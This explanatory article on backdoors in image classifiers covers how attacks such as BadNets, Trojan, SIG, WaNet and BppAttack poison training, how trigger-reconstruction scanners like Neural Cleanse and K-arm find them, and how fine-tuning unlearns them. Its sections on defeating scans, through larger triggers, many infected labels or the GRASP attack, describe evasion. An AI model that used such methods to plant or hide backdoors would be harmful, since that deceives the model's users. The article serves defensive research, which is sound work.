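# Removing backdoors by reconstructing the trigger and unlearning it

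## Backdoors, triggers and what a repair must achieve

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during or after training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might identify staff correctly but admit anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on neural networks in 2017, and most work since then concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In one family of repairs, the defender searches the model for a pattern that sets off the backdoor, then trains the model to ignore that pattern.

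Training a large network is expensive, so many users hire an outside company to do it or download a trained network and adapt it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in either case. The network scores well when the customer tests it on held-out images, and the test doesn't reveal the backdoor because none of those images contains the trigger.

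Users who train their own models run a similar risk through their data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) lists ways an attacker can tamper with it. An outsider can post doctored images on the web for scrapers to collect, or send them directly to a service that gathers user data. In federated learning, where many devices train one shared model, each device's owner has full control over the data on it.

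### How an attacker plants a backdoor

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its outputs on a set of training images match their labels. In the basic attack, the attacker applies the trigger to only some of those images and changes their labels to the target label. A clean image with a trigger applied is called a stamped image.

Ordinary training on the poisoned data installs the backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) expresses the training objective as the sum of two errors, one over the untouched images and one over the stamped images with the attacker's labels. The stamped images come from many classes and share little except the trigger, so the easiest way for the network to reduce the second error is to output the target label whenever the trigger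 is present.

Gu and colleagues first tried a backdoor attack on handwritten digits, with a trigger as small as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They ran the attack for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over a normally trained network, and at most 0.09% of stamped digits did not get the false label. The attack worked with stamped images making up as little as 10% of the training data. For traffic signs, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In that network's last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that responded only when the trigger was present.

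A supplier who runs the whole training process can also change the training procedure, and several of the subtler attacks below depend on that. Much weaker attackers can also succeed. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows neither the model nor its training data and can only add a few samples to that data. Around 50 added images were enough to make the backdoor work more than 90% of the time in a face-recognition network with about 600,000 training images.

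Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered, by optimisation against a given model, to make that model misclassify them. Adversarial examples exploit flaws that networks have even when nobody has tampered with them, and an attacker usually computes a new alteration for each image. A backdoor, by contrast, exists only because someone put it there, and in the simplest attacks one trigger works on any image.

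### Stamping an image

The simplest triggers are patches. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, an early method for finding and removing backdoors, describe the stamping of a patch with a formula that most later work shares:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern (an image of the same size) and m is the mask, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The formula applies to each pixel separately. A pixel keeps its original value where m is 0 and takes the pattern's value where m is 1.

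For example, four neighbouring pixels of a grey image might have brightness 200, 120, 60 and 90, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the mask is 0, 0, 0, 1 and the pattern is 255 everywhere, the first three pixels keep their values and the fourth becomes 0·90 + 1·255 = 255, a white dot. If the mask value at the fourth pixel is 0.2 instead, that pixel becomes 0.8·90 + 0.2·255 = 123, a somewhat lighter grey that a viewer could easily miss.

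### The attacks that serve as tests

Researchers who propose a repair usually test it on a standard set of attacks. The choice of attacks matters because they differ in the properties that a search for the trigger relies on.

In its simplest form, the BadNets attack of Gu and colleagues stamps a fixed patch in the same place on each poisoned image, using a mask of zeros and ones, and changes the image's label to the target.

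Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced the Trojan attack in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. It starts from a trained model and needs none of its training data. The attacker fixes the patch's shape, then adjusts its colours until they strongly activate a chosen neuron inside the network, in one illustration raising its value from 0.1 to 10. The attacker then retrains the later layers to connect that neuron to the target label, using substitute images computed from the model. Liu, Ma and colleagues found that an arbitrary logo hardly worked as a trigger, because it affects most neurons slightly and none strongly.

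Blended, from Chen and colleagues, overlays the whole image with a faint pattern, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise. It uses the patch formula with the same small mask value at every pixel. The attacker can poison the training data with a barely visible overlay and use a stronger one later to trigger the backdoor.

Changed labels can give an attack away to anyone who inspects the training data, so two of the attacks leave them correct. Stamping the trigger on images that already belong to the target class is not enough. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) found that even with 25% poisoning, only one class had a success rate above 50%, because the network can recognise a bird without the patch. The paper therefore makes the stamped images harder to recognise, either by blending them towards another class with a generative model or by adding an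 adversarial perturbation, so that the network relies on the trigger.

*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) introduces SIG, an attack that adds a weak signal to images of the target class without changing their labels. For traffic signs, the signal was a horizontal sine wave with six cycles across the image that changed the brightness by up to 20 levels in either direction. The attack needs many altered images. On handwritten digits, where the signal was a gradual ramp in brightness, it weakened quickly once less than a fifth of the target class was altered.

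*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. It also trains the classifier to label an image correctly when it carries a trigger generated for another image. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the classifier assigned the target label to 99.32% of images carrying their own trigger and correctly classified 88.16% of images carrying another image's trigger.

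In WaNet, the same two researchers (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) then replaced patterns with one fixed, smooth warp that bends the image slightly. When they trained with the warp alone, the network learned tiny pixel artefacts instead, which made the backdoor easy for Neural Cleanse to detect. They added training images with randomly disturbed warps and correct labels, so that only the exact warp activates the backdoor. In a human inspection test, people misjudged 28% of the images, against less than 8% for each of four older attacks.

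BppAttack, by Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), triggers its backdoor by reducing the number of colours in an image. It rounds each colour value from 256 possible levels to 32, so that a value of 100 becomes about 99, and then spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to avoid visible bands. A change this small is hard for a network to learn. The attackers have to control the training, and they include adversarial examples aimed at the target label to teach the network that other small disturbances are not the trigger.

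No single mask and pattern reproduces a warp or a rounding rule across many images, because the change at each pixel depends on the image content there. Input-Aware fits the formula, but only with a different t for each x. So none of these three attacks has a single fixed patch for a defender to find.

### What the defender has to work with

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the usual modest assumptions about what the defender has. The defender has the weights of the backdoored model and a clean set, a small collection of trigger-free images with correct labels, but not the trigger, the target label or the poisoned images. In the paper's experiments, the clean set is 5% of the benign training data, roughly 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

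Discarding the model is often safest, but it is not always possible. Wang and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse* that a user may lack the expertise and hardware to train a replacement, may depend on a particular pre-trained network, or may never have had the original training data. A clean set of a few thousand images is too small to train a good classifier from scratch, but it is enough to adjust one that already works.

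### Three measures of a repair

Fully grading a repair requires the true trigger, which the defender lacks, so only researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can do it. They use three metrics.

- Attack success rate is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label once they carry the true trigger. Images whose correct label is already the target do not count, since the "attack" would succeed on them without any backdoor.
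- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. A defender can estimate this one without help.
- Recovered accuracy is the share of those same triggered images that get their correct label. Wei and colleagues call it robust accuracy.

A good repair brings the attack success rate close to zero, preserves clean accuracy, and raises accuracy on triggered inputs nearly to the level of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy before the repair also matters, because some attacks lower it. Wei and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 for every attack, which for SIG means every image in one of the ten classes. The SIG model had a clean accuracy of 84.48%, while the models with the six other backdoors all scored above 90%. Barni and colleagues had warned that if too large a share of a class is altered, the network relies on the trigger signal and neglects the real features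 of the class. Several repairs then raised the SIG model's clean accuracy.

A repair should restore correct answers on triggered inputs as well as lower attack success. Suppose an animal classifier has ten classes and a backdoor with the target label "frog". A tester applies the true trigger to 1,000 pictures of the other nine animals. Before the repair, the model classifies 980 of them as frogs and 15 correctly. After the repair, it classifies none as frogs, 300 correctly, and the remaining 700 as some other wrong animal. Attack success has fallen from 98% to zero, but recovered accuracy, the share of triggered pictures classified correctly, is only 30%. Anyone who knows the trigger can still make the classifier fail on most pictures, though they can no longer choose which wrong answer it gives.

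Real repairs can block an attack and still leave triggered images misclassified. Wei and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then trains the rest a little further. On a CIFAR-10 model with the Input-Aware backdoor, it cut attack success to 0.04% and left clean accuracy at 91.74%, but recovered accuracy was only 44.54%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder benchmark, a model with the WaNet backdoor had 3.94% attack success and 53.84% clean accuracy after fine-pruning, but its recovered accuracy was 2.38%, meaning that it still misclassified almost every image warped by the trigger.

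Summary scores can hide poor recovery. The "defense effectiveness rating" in the same experiments rewards a fall in attack success and deducts any loss of clean accuracy, but it does not include recovered accuracy. On the Input-Aware model just mentioned, fine-pruning scored 99.11 out of 100, the best of the seven methods tested. The repair from *Neural Cleanse* scored 98.75 but recovered 90.87% of the triggered images, about twice as many as fine-pruning.

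### Reconstruct, then fine-tune

Trigger-based repair has two steps. The defender first reconstructs a trigger by using the clean set to search the model for a pattern or transformation that pushes images of other classes to one label. The defender then stamps the reconstructed trigger onto clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the model by briefly continuing its training from the existing weights. In this setting, the second step is called unlearning. For example, if the attacker trained the network to classify a horse with the trigger as a frog, the defender trains it on horses with the reconstructed trigger and the label "horse". Using correct labels is meant to raise recovered accuracy as well as lower attack success. How well the repair works on the true trigger, which the defender never sees, depends on how similarly the network responds to the two triggers.

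## Reconstructing a trigger patch by optimisation

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) reconstructs a trigger without knowing the target label. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to clean images from all the other classes. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor with that target label, and Neural Cleanse uses that patch as the reconstructed trigger. Many later scanners keep this design but change the search method.

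### The search for a single label

The search runs the stamping formula, x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t, in the opposite direction from the attacker. The attacker picks a mask m and a pattern t, then trains the model's weights to respond to them. The defender holds the weights fixed and adjusts m and t. For a candidate label y, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x')) + λ·|m|

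over the clean images x. Here f(x') is the model's output on the stamped image. The cross-entropy error ℓ is close to zero when the model gives y a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. |m| is the sum of the mask values over all pixels. A patch that completely replaces 16 pixels has size 16, and so does a patch that blends into 32 pixels at half strength. The number λ sets the price of a larger mask.

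Attackers often use masks made only of zeros and ones, but the search needs the values in between so that it can change the mask in small steps. For example, an optimiser can lower a mask value from 0.40 to 0.38 if the gradient of the objective (its slope) shows that this will reduce it.

No single λ suits every model and label. If λ is too low, the patch can spread over most of the image, since covering a stop sign with a picture of another sign will always change the label. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks to almost nothing and the images keep their correct labels. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the patch keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to y. They can raise λ to shrink the mask while the patch meets this threshold, and they lower λ to let the mask grow when it doesn't. The search runs until it converges. Detection did not depend much on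 the exact threshold.

The search in the main experiments used the full training set, which many defenders don't have. A repeat of the scan with half of each test set still separated every backdoored model from its clean counterpart.

### Why the target label needs a smaller mask

Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic-sign classifier to output "yield" whenever a white 4×4 square appears in the bottom right corner. The square covers 16 pixels and sends nearly every image to "yield", so the smallest mask for that label can't be larger than about 16 pixels. Labels without a backdoor need much larger masks. To turn every kind of sign into "no entry", for example, a patch has to hide or outweigh the features that identify each one.

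The argument depends on the attacker having used a small trigger, as attackers usually do to avoid notice. It also concerns the smallest mask that exists, but a gradient search may find a larger one.

### Picking out the odd label

A search over all labels yields one mask size per label, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. It is the median of the distances between each mask size and the median size. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations when the sizes follow a normal distribution, so an index above 2 then means a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier. Neural Cleanse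 flags such a label only if its mask is smaller than the median, because an unusually large mask doesn't indicate a backdoor.

In an invented example, a ten-class model has mask sizes 15, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 100. The distances from it are 85, 20, 10, 5, 0, 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and their median is 10. The label with size 15 has an index of 85 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.7, far above the threshold. The label with size 80 scores only about 1.3. A test based on the mean and standard deviation would give a weaker signal, placing the suspicious label only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, because the tiny mask lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

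The researchers scanned four models with BadNets backdoors, triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image, and two face-recognition models with Trojan attack backdoors, whose triggers covered 7%. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. The scan flagged the true target label in every backdoored model. It also wrongly flagged 23 labels in a face-recognition model that recognised 1,283 people, and one label in a Trojan model.

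### What the search returns

The reconstructed trigger works at least as well as the attacker's. In all six models it sent more than 97.5% of images to the target label, as expected, because the search optimises for this. But it need not look like the true trigger. Wang and colleagues compared the two by mask size and by the neurons they excite. For the neurons, they took the 1% in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each trigger, then divided the number in both groups by the number in at least one. The result ranges from 0, if the groups share no neurons, to 1, if they are identical.

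| Model | True trigger size | Reconstructed size | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (BadNets) | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| Traffic signs (BadNets) | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| YouTube faces (BadNets) | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| PubFig faces (BadNets) | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
| Trojan, square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan, watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

In the BadNets models, the reconstruction appeared in the right corner and roughly matched the white square, though often with a few pixels missing or some colour added. These differences arise because training doesn't necessarily teach a network the trigger's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different pattern may work best. The penalty on mask size also removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need.

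The reconstructed patches matched the true triggers much less closely in the Trojan models. They were in different parts of the image, looked different and were several times smaller. They activated the neurons behind the backdoor, but less strongly than the true triggers did. In the Trojan model with the square trigger, those neurons had an average activation of 2.14 on clean images, 17.11 with the true trigger and 8.10 with the reconstruction. For handwritten digits, the figures were 1.19, 4.74 and 4.20. According to the researchers, the Trojan attack tunes a few chosen neurons and disturbs others as a side effect, so a wide range of patterns can set off the backdoor, and the search returns the most compact one. Such a patch is good evidence that a backdoor exists, but it is a less reliable substitute for the true trigger when the defender repairs the model.

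### Where the scan breaks

Making the trigger bigger is the simplest way to defeat the outlier test. On the traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in steps from 4×4 pixels to 16×16, a quarter of the image. Beyond 14×14, the mask for the target label was as large as those for ordinary labels, and the anomaly index fell below 2. Models with many classes need larger patches to reach an ordinary label, so the mask for a large trigger still stands out as unusually small. The scan caught triggers covering up to 39% of the image on the 1,283-person face model, compared with 18% on the ten-class digit model. Filling the square with random colours did not prevent detection.

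An attacker can also defeat the test by planting backdoors in many labels. The test assumes that most labels are clean, and it fails when small masks are too common to be outliers. If five labels in the invented ten-class model had backdoors, with mask sizes 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25, and the other five had sizes 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, the median would fall to 62.5 and the median absolute deviation would rise to 43.5. The label with size 15 would then score only about 0.7. On traffic signs, the real scan became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. On digits, it worked with up to three of the ten labels infected.

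Only the statistical test fails in this case. The search still reconstructed the correct trigger for every infected label, with a smaller mask than for any clean label, so a defender could find the backdoors by inspecting the patches by eye. When several triggers target the same label, however, a single search returns only one of them.

A backdoor may also work only on images from certain source classes. The standard search looks for one patch that moves images from every class to the target label, which the true trigger of such a backdoor does not do. Searching each pair of source and target labels separately worked on a digit model with one such backdoor, but a model with N classes requires N × (N − 1) searches, or 999,000 for 1,000 classes.

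Even the ordinary scan is slow for models with many classes, because the time it takes grows in proportion to their number. Scanning the 1,283-person model took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all, and a full scan of a larger Trojan model could take up to 17 days. To save time, Wang and colleagues stopped every search after about ten iterations and finished it only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and for 100 random labels, which they used to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. On the 1,283-person model, this cut the time to 1.3 hours and still identified the target label. The shortcut relies on the target label having one of the smallest masks early in the search, and later work showed that it often doesn't.

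All these searches look for a fixed patch. Triggers that warp or recolour the whole image need other methods, which a later section covers.

### Searching without a mask

Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, trace some of Neural Cleanse's trouble to the way it multiplies the mask by the pattern. Stamping the patch changes a pixel by m·(t − x), where m is the mask value, t is the pattern's colour and x is the original pixel. When m is close to zero, changing t barely affects the image, so the gradient carries little information about which colour would work. Similarly, when t is close to x, the gradient carries little information about m. The search can get stuck at a poor combination of mask and pattern that no small step improves.

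Neural Cleanse tends to leave tiny mask values over much of the image. In one test, researchers searched a clean CIFAR-10 model for a patch that would make it classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse changed 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and fooled the model 66% of the time. Most of the changes were slight, but the success rate fell quickly once only about 150 remained. The researchers' own method reached 83% by changing 39 pixels.

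That method does away with the mask and optimises the change to each pixel directly. Each colour value x gets two unbounded numbers, p for brightening and n for darkening:

x' = x + 255·½(tanh(p) + 1) − 255·½(tanh(n) + 1)

with the result clipped to the valid range from 0 to 255. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends, so each added or subtracted amount runs from 0 to 255. At p = −3, for instance, the pixel brightens by about 0.6 of a level, which nobody would see. At p = 0 the change is 127.5 levels, and at p = 3 it is about 254. The flat stretch on the left lets a pixel settle at "no change" and stay there, while a strong enough gradient can still pull it out again.

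Each pixel has separate tanh curves for darkening and brightening, and both are flat near zero change. A single tanh covering both would put "no change" on the steep part of the curve, where the optimiser rarely settles. The size penalty sums a stretched version of the two curves over the image. For each pixel it counts only the colour channel with the largest change, so changing all three channels adds no more to the penalty than changing one of them by the same amount.

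Tao and colleagues measured the gains mostly on clean models, by searching for patches that exploit a model's ordinary weaknesses. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they tried eight pairs of source and target classes. Neural Cleanse patches altered more than 25,000 pixels, about half the image, and fooled the model on 42% of unseen images on average. Their mask-free patches altered between 432 and 822 pixels, worked on 62% and took about half as long to find. On CIFAR-10, trimming the Neural Cleanse patches to the same number of pixels as the mask-free patches cut their success rate from about 66% to 40%, compared with 78% for the mask-free patches. Rotating the image by two degrees also made most Neural Cleanse patches useless.

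The improvement was smaller on backdoored models. Adding the search to K-arm, a scanner that was already nearly 90% accurate, raised accuracy by 2% in a test on 300 models. The gain was clearer on four models with the warping attack WaNet, where the anomaly index was between 2.25 and 3.15, compared with 1.03 to 1.74 for Neural Cleanse. Although the warp is not a patch, the networks had also learned low-level features such as curly lines, which a small pattern could imitate. A faster version of the method, which replaces the tanh curves in the image formula with straight lines, worked well on clean models but not on backdoored ones. The researchers suspect that poisoned training makes a model's decision boundaries more irregular, so the search needs the smoother curve.

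A smaller patch makes detection easier, since the outlier test looks for small masks, but it is not necessarily closer to the true trigger. The reconstructions for the Trojan models were already far smaller than the attacker's patches, and the two shared only about a tenth of their most important neurons.

### Choosing which labels and shapes to search

K-arm scheduling is meant to reduce the computation needed to scan many labels. It is named after the problem of a gambler choosing which of K slot machines to keep playing. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) give every label two short rounds of search, then usually spend each further round on the label whose patch is small or has been shrinking quickly. In 30% of rounds they pick a label at random, so that a target label with a slow start gets another chance. After the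 opening rounds, the true target had the smallest patch in only 60–70% of the backdoored models they sampled, and the share rose to about 90% as the search went on. Neural Cleanse's early cut-off can therefore discard the right label.

K-arm adds a quick screen that drops labels the model rarely ranks highly on clean images. It also tests for false alarms, which can occur when two classes are similar, such as cats and dogs. A small patch that copies a natural feature, such as a dog's nose, can turn one class into the other, and this can work in both directions. A backdoor usually works in only one, so K-arm also searches in reverse and discounts pairs that are easy to flip both ways.

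They tested the system on models from TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Over the second, third and fourth rounds, the full system classified 89% of the models correctly and took 278 seconds on each, while Neural Cleanse classified 57% correctly and took some 32,000 seconds on each. Scheduling alone reached 79%, and the reverse search accounted for most of the remaining gain. These figures cover polygon-shaped patches and exclude models whose trigger was an image filter.

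A topological prior favours a mask that forms one connected piece, as a real sticker does. Neural Cleanse's penalty limits only the mask's total size, so the mask can scatter in specks across the image. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) treats the mask as a landscape, with its values as heights, and penalises every peak except the most prominent. The penalty for each peak is the square of its height above the pass where it joins a higher peak. A second peak of height 0.5, with a pass at 0.1, adds (0.5 − 0.1)², or 0.16. Minimising the penalty lowers that peak and raises the pass, so the speck either vanishes or merges with the main patch, which can still take any connected shape.

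Their method also avoids searching each label in turn by looking for any patch that changes the model's answer. It repeats the search three times, rewarding patches that differ from the earlier ones. A separate classifier then judges from the patches whether the model has a backdoor. On the fourth TrojAI round, the method reached an AUC of 0.92, against 0.58 for Neural Cleanse. AUC is the probability of ranking a random backdoored model above a random clean one, and guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.89 without the topological penalty and 0.85 with a single patch. The drop of 0.03 without the penalty is smaller than the variation between test runs, so it is uncertain whether the penalty improves detection. The penalty did reduce the search from 50 steps to about 30.

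*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, IARPA's final report on the competition (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the competition's most successful approach to detection. It performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, which also covered language models and other systems. However, it relies on the trigger being consistent and having a small effect in feature space, the numbers a network computes in its inner layers. Backdoored models often respond to a slightly altered trigger much as they do to the exact one, which makes the trigger easier for a gradient search to find. An attacker who controls training can prevent this with an attack called GRASP, which changes how the model responds to slightly altered triggers so that gradient-based searches miss the exact one while the backdoor keeps working.

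## Fine-tuning on stamped images with correct labels

Once a scan has returned a reconstructed trigger, the defender fine-tunes the model on images that carry it and keep their correct labels.

### The objective and Neural Cleanse's recipe

The fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to minimise

(1 − s)·[average of ℓ(y, f(x))] + s·[average of ℓ(y, f(x'))]

The first average runs over clean images x and the second over stamped images x'. In both, y is the image's correct label, whereas in the trigger search it was the suspected label. The mask and pattern that produce x' stay fixed, and only the weights change. The stamped fraction s is the share of fine-tuning images that carry the reconstructed trigger. The first average keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, while the second trains it to ignore the trigger.

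Many later repairs minimise the same kind of sum and differ mainly in how they produce the stamped images. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives its general form as the error on clean images plus the error on trigger-like inputs with their true labels. The second term leaves out images of the target class, whose correct label is already the target.

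Training on stamped images with correct labels lowers the target class's score and raises the correct class's score. Cross-entropy pushes the correct label's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label, and pushes every other label's score down in proportion to its own probability. Suppose a backdoored animal classifier gives a stamped horse a probability of 0.98 for "frog" and 0.01 for "horse". The first update pushes the frog score down in proportion to 0.98 and the horse score up in proportion to 0.99.

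The upward push matters because some backdoors work by lowering the scores of other labels instead of raising the target's. *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020), a dissertation by one of the researchers behind Neural Cleanse, compares the scores of a backdoored traffic-sign model with and without the trigger. The trigger lowered the scores of the correct label and other clean labels, which left the target label with the highest score.

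Wang and colleagues built the fine-tuning set by sampling 10% of the original clean training data and stamping the reconstructed trigger on 20% of the sample, without changing any labels. They then trained the model for one epoch, a single pass through the set. The traffic-sign model had 35,288 training images, so its repair used about 3,500, of which about 700 carried the trigger. For the PubFig face model, which had only 5,850 training images, they used all of them. Unlearning took 10 to 100 times less computation than training a model from scratch. They found that the results depended little on the sample size or the stamped fraction, which a later section examines with other experiments.

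### An example with one weight

A toy model shows why the stamped images are necessary and why the quality of the reconstruction matters. The model has a single output, a score z for the target label, which it converts into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The trigger excites one internal feature, whose value a is 0 on clean images and 1 on images with the true trigger. A weight v connects the feature to the score. For an image from some other class,

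z = −4 + v·a

Without the trigger, the score is −4 and the target's probability is about 0.02. Poisoned training has set v to 8, so the true trigger raises the score to 4 and the probability to 0.98.

The defender now fine-tunes on images of this class with correct labels. To keep the example simple, the part of the model that produces the −4 stays fixed. The images do not belong to the target class, so the error on each is −ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to v is p·a. On a clean image a is 0, so the slope is 0 and v stays at 8 no matter how many clean images the defender uses. On an image with the true trigger the slope is initially 0.98, and each update lowers v. With a step size of 1, v falls to 7.02 after the first update and to 3.81 after the fifth, when the target's probability is 45%. The updates shrink as p falls, so it takes another 20 to bring the probability below 5%.

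Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, gave the same reason for the weakness of ordinary fine-tuning. They argued that the neurons that carry a backdoor output zero on clean images, so gradient descent does not change their weights. Fine-tuning on clean data until the model stopped improving cut attack success only from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic-sign model and from 77% to 43.5% on a speech model. But it cut attack success from 100% to zero on a face-recognition model with a sunglasses trigger. A slope of exactly zero is therefore a simplification, and some backdoors depend on weights that clean images do change.

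The defender doesn't have the true trigger, and the reconstructed one may excite the feature only at some strength c between 0 and 1. An image stamped with the reconstructed trigger has the score −4 + c·v. A probability of 5% corresponds to a score of −2.94, so if training stops when the probability on these images falls below 5%, v is about 1.06/c. The true trigger still excites the feature fully, so an image stamped with it has the score −4 + 1.06/c.

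| Strength c of the reconstruction | Weight v after training | Target probability, reconstructed trigger | Target probability, true trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 5% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 4.22 | 5% | 56% |

The defender can measure only the third column, which is the same in every row.

The last row makes the repair look better than it would be. At c = 0.25, the reconstructed trigger would reach a probability of only 12% before any fine-tuning, so a search that requires 99% success would never return it. A real patch that excites the backdoor feature weakly has to get the rest of its score from other features. Suppose it adds 2 to the score through the trigger feature (0.25 × 8) and another 6 through a second feature, which has a value of 1 and a weight of 6. Its score is then 4, the same as the true trigger's. The slope for each weight is p times the value of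 its feature, so the second weight falls four times as fast as v. By the time the patch gives the target a probability of only 5%, the second weight has dropped from 6 to about −0.5, but v has only dropped from 8 to 6.37. The true trigger, which doesn't excite the second feature, still gives the target a probability of 91%.

The same rule holds for the last layer of a real network. Zhu and colleagues show that the gradient of a linear classifier's output with respect to its weights is its input feature vector, so training on an image changes each weight in proportion to how strongly the image activates the matching neuron. Using a linear approximation of training, they conclude that removing a backdoor completely requires updates that are opposite in direction to the weight change the backdoor made and orthogonal to the changes that taught the model its ordinary task.

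Real triggers excite many neurons at once, but a single direction in feature space can summarise much of the effect. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, estimated this direction by subtracting the average features of clean images from the average features of the same images with the trigger. When they multiplied it by the last layer's weights, the target label's score rose sharply and the other scores barely changed. The strength c then corresponds to how far a patch moves an image along that direction. Yao's traffic-sign model fits this description less well, because its trigger worked by lowering the other scores.

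Even with a perfect reconstruction, the toy repair stops at v = 1.06 instead of reaching zero, so a little of the backdoor remains. Attackers can exploit such remnants. Zhu and colleagues took models in which three recent repairs had reduced attack success to a low level, and fine-tuned them for a few epochs on data containing a few poisoned samples. Attack success rose above 80% in most cases, but it stayed low when models that had never had a backdoor were fine-tuned the same way.

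The example also assumes that the backdoor depends on a weight that training can lower. An attacker can instead build a backdoor into the network's structure, for example as an extra computation that runs only when the trigger is present. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), such backdoors provide little gradient for fine-tuning, and unlearning does not fully remove them.

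### Results on six models

Wang and colleagues repaired all six models they had scanned and then tested them with the true trigger. They also ran two controls on the same samples of training data. In one, they stamped the 20% of images with the true trigger instead of the reconstructed one, which shows how well the method works when the trigger is known exactly. In the other, they used only clean images.

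Attack success rate with the true trigger, in per cent:

| Model | Before repair | Reconstructed trigger | True trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (BadNets) | 99.90 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 93.37 |
| Traffic signs (BadNets) | 97.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 95.69 |
| YouTube faces (BadNets) | 97.20 | 6.70 | 0.00 | 95.10 |
| PubFig faces (BadNets) | 97.03 | 6.09 | 1.41 | 93.30 |
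| Trojan, square | 99.90 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 10.91 |
| Trojan, watermark | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy, in per cent:

| Model | Before repair | Reconstructed trigger | True trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (BadNets) | 98.54 | 97.69 | 97.77 | 97.38 |
| Traffic signs (BadNets) | 96.51 | 92.91 | 90.06 | 92.02 |
| YouTube faces (BadNets) | 97.50 | 97.90 | 97.90 | 97.80 |
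| PubFig faces (BadNets) | 95.69 | 97.38 | 97.38 | 97.69 |
| Trojan, square | 70.80 | 79.20 | 79.60 | 79.50 |
| Trojan, watermark | 71.40 | 78.80 | 79.60 | 79.50 |

The BadNets models behaved much like the toy model. Fine-tuning for an epoch on clean images lowered attack success by only about 2 to 7 percentage points, while fine-tuning on the same images with a fifth of them stamped with the reconstructed trigger lowered it to between 0.14% and 6.70%.

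On digits and traffic signs, fine-tuning with the reconstructed trigger worked about as well as with the true one. On the two face models it left 6 to 7% attack success, compared with 0% and 1.41% for the true trigger. Less attack success remained on models where Wang and colleagues measured more neuron overlap between the two triggers, with traffic signs having the most overlap, followed by digits, PubFig and YouTube faces. The toy model predicts this, because a reconstruction that shares fewer neurons with the true trigger has less effect on the weights the true trigger relies on. But these are only four models, and they also differ in size, number of classes and amount of fine-tuning data.

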